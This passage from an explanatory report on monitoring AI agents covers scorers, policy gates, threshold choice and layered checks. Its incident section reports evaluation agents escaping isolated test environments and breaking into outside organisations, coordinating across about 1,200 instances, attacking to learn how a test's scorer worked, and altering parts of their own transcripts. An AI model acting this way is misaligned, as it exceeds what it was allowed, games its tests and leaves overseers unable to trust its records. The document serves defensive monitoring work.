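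The more often a scorer runs, the faster it must be. A judge that takes eight seconds would add 40 seconds to a run if it checked all five tool calls, but only eight if it checked just the refund. In the espresso machine run, where the manager took 20 minutes to answer, the customer would hardly notice another eight seconds.

How accurate a judge must be depends on the consequences of a mistake. Each month, the large retailer's judge correctly flags 180 gift card refunds made without the customer's consent and wrongly flags 96 that the customer had agreed to. If the retailer refused every flagged refund, it would turn away those 96 customers. If it instead held flagged refunds for a person to review, staff would get 276 cases a month, about nine a day, most of them real violations. The judge may therefore be accurate enough for holding refunds but not for refusing them.

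A gate also has to be consistent. AgentCore can run a classifier inside a Cedar rule and compare its 0-to-1 score with a threshold. Jinno (2026) tested such a rule for blocking violent messages in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*. It blocked the same Japanese threat in three of four attempts, probably because the score was close to the threshold. Four attempts are too few to measure a rate, but if each had a 25% chance of getting through, a person who tried four times would have a 68% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.75⁴). This inconsistency matters much less when a team only wants to know roughly how common threats are.

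Jinno also found two faults that would not have affected users in a scorer or in log-only mode. AWS accepted a rule that covered two services, but the rule blocked every request to one of them. Another rule, meant to hide email addresses, blocked every reply that the agent sent piece by piece, because the check needs a complete response.

To choose a threshold, AWS recommends running the rule in log-only mode for days or weeks, labelling some of the requests and comparing the results at several thresholds. Suppose the shop labels 100 attempts to manipulate its agent and 10,000 ordinary messages, and each false block costs $2:

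| Threshold | Attempts blocked | Ordinary messages blocked | Total cost if a miss costs $50 | Total cost if a miss costs $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 | 300 | $850 | $3,100 |
| 0.5 | 88 | 60 | $720 | $6,120 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 10 | $1,520 | $15,020 |

The middle threshold is best when misses do little harm, and the lowest is best when they do a lot. If attempts are rarer in live traffic than in the sample, false blocks account for more of the total harm, and a higher threshold may be better.

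AWS's documentation is inconsistent about which scores a trial rule records. According to the instructions, the rule emits a score for every request, but the description of the metric covers only requests that matched the rule. With a trial threshold of 0.7, the shop might therefore never get the scores below 0.7 that it needs for the comparison. Setting the trial threshold close to zero avoids this problem without affecting customers.

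### Reviewing flagged sessions

Operators can also use scoring to compare two ways of stopping actions. Anthropic took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model then graded each session again on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of any harm, with 0 for overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a live database and 10 for leaking a company's entire source code. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, to distinguish harm the user requested from harm the agent initiated.

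Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those under auto mode contained harm of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested. Anthropic found a lower rate under auto mode at every severity level it tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic didn't publish how many sessions it flagged in each mode. The overall rates could be quite different. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode:

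| Mode | Sessions flagged | Share of these with serious unrequested harm | Sessions with such harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 1,000 | 6.3% | 63 |
| Auto mode, flagged equally often | 1,000 | 2.4% | 24 |
| Auto mode, flagged three times as often | 3,000 | 2.4% | 72 |

The two modes would be equally harmful if the safety system flagged auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often. It might do so because those sessions run longer. It might also flag them less often, which would make auto mode look even better. The figures also omit harm in unflagged sessions. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing safer work.

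Anthropic's experiment with paid testers avoided these problems because auto mode and the testers faced the same dangerous commands. The flagged sessions add some support from real use, but they can't show on their own that auto mode more than halves serious harm. Anthropic could remove much of the doubt by publishing the number of sessions in each mode and grading a random sample of the unflagged ones.

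OpenAI's triage agent also covers only some runs, because it reads Codex logs after a security alert. It helps staff tell harmless mistakes from cases they need to escalate, but OpenAI gives no figures for how often its analysis is right. This should save staff time on each alert, but the agent can't find a violation that raised no alert, such as a polite email to the wrong customer.

### Two incidents that came to light late

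Two incidents in 2026 show what a later review can add. In both, developers were testing their AI models' hacking skills when the models broke into the systems of outside organisations.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had run the evaluations without Auto-review and the other safeguards it uses in its products, in order to measure the models' full abilities. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI connected it with its own agents. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how Hugging Face detected and analysed the intrusion, largely with its own AI. IT Brief Australia reports that a language model sorted the security records and the combined signals revealed the break-in. Analysis agents then went through more than 17,000 logged events.

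OpenAI had received several warnings of its own. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board and gaining internet access it should not have |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a security evaluation, and the on-call team advises that stopping the evaluation is unnecessary |
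| July 5 | A second alert follows an outage. Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and take it offline |
| July 7 | Security evaluations resume |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19 | OpenAI receives another alert |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion, informs Hugging Face and begins containment |

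Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Monitoring alerted staff two weeks before the breach, but their response was too weak. This suggests that a team should decide in advance which alerts stop a run automatically.

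METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26, six weeks after the breach. The review found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. A scorer that read one run at a time would have had difficulty detecting the scale of this activity.

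METR also concluded that the attack's main purpose was to learn how the test's scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. The difference matters because better protection for the answers would not remove the motive to learn how the scorer worked.

The review also raised doubts about the traces. METR found that agents had altered parts of the record in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined, though all the cases it noticed were small in scale. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. The two statements are hard to reconcile. Cryptographic fingerprints would not solve the problem, because they reveal changes to existing log entries but not entries that were false from the start. An operator needs a second record that the agent can't reach, such as one made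 by a separate gateway, to compare with the first.

Such a review is expensive. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of model access. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. They later found cases of tampering that their automatic search had missed.

OpenAI later ran Auto-review on recorded runs from the incident. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Like other tests on recorded runs, these can't show what the agents would have tried after a refusal, which matters here because the agents were unusually persistent.

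OpenAI's disclosure led to the discovery of the second incident. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 past evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet on July 23. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day, it had found that Claude models had broken into three real organisations in six runs, the earliest in April. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them. By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

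Anthropic had the evidence for up to three months, and found it in about a day once it looked. Reviewing a small random sample would probably not have helped, because only six of the 141,006 runs were involved, and a sample of 1,000 would have had a 4% chance of including any of them. A code check of every run for contact with outside addresses might have found them much sooner, and a gate that blocked such contact could have prevented them. Anthropic says that better checks of internet access before the tests and live monitoring of the logs would have helped.

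### Whether two layers are better than one

A scorer behind a gate reduces the number of violations that nobody notices, but the size of the reduction depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 violations, the gate misses 17% of them and the scorer, tested on the same violations, misses 10%:

| Relation between the errors | Violations the gate allows | Of these, missed by the scorer | Missed by both, as a share of all attempts |
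|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 170 | 17 | 1.7% |
| Coincide as far as possible | 170 | 100 | 10% |

In the second case, the scorer misses 59% of the violations that get past the gate, although its average miss rate is only 10%. The shop should therefore test its scorer on violations that the gate allowed. In both cases, 170 violations get past the gate, and the scorer only affects how many of them the shop finds out about.

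Anthropic's experiment with paid testers offers some evidence on shared errors. Auto mode and the testers both missed 110 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 10.4%. If their errors had been independent, the expected share would have been:

*testers' miss rate × auto mode's miss rate = 0.864 × 0.110 ≈ 9.5%*

That is about 100 commands. Commands that got past auto mode were therefore more likely than others to get past the testers, and chance alone would produce an overlap this large less than 1% of the time. But the extra overlap was only about ten commands, so auto mode and the testers did badly together mainly because the testers missed so much on their own.

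In live use, nobody can count what both layers missed, and a common way to estimate it is misleading when errors are shared. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching fish on two occasions and counting how many turn up both times. The same formula for violations, with the gate in log-only mode, is:

*total ≈ (found by the gate × found by the scorer) ÷ found by both*

The gate finds 830 violations and the scorer finds 900. If their errors are independent, 747 violations are on both lists, and the formula correctly gives a total of 1,000. If their errors coincide, the scorer finds all 830 violations that the gate found, and the formula gives 900. The shop would then conclude that it had found every violation when it had missed 100.

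Planting violations in test runs avoids this difficulty, because the shop knows how many there are. Of 200 planted violations, about 3 would get past both layers if the layers' errors were independent, and up to 20 if they coincided. The test only measures how the layers handle the kinds of violation that somebody thought to plant.

Using a different model as the scorer is an easy way to reduce shared errors. It should work better than asking one model several times, which mostly repeated the same mistakes in Mohammadi's test. But different companies train their models on much of the same text, so two models may still accept the same plausible excuse.

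Giving the gate and the judge different inputs may help more. If both rely on the agent's claim that the manager approved a refund, one false claim can mislead both. A scorer that looks up the approval in the shop's records doesn't depend on that claim. OpenAI drew a similar lesson about security from the Hugging Face breach and recommended several overlapping controls that work independently.

Human reviewers can find mistakes that the gate and the scorer share if their sample includes runs that both passed, but they may have to review thousands of runs to find a rare violation. Reviewers also need more time and context than Anthropic's testers had.
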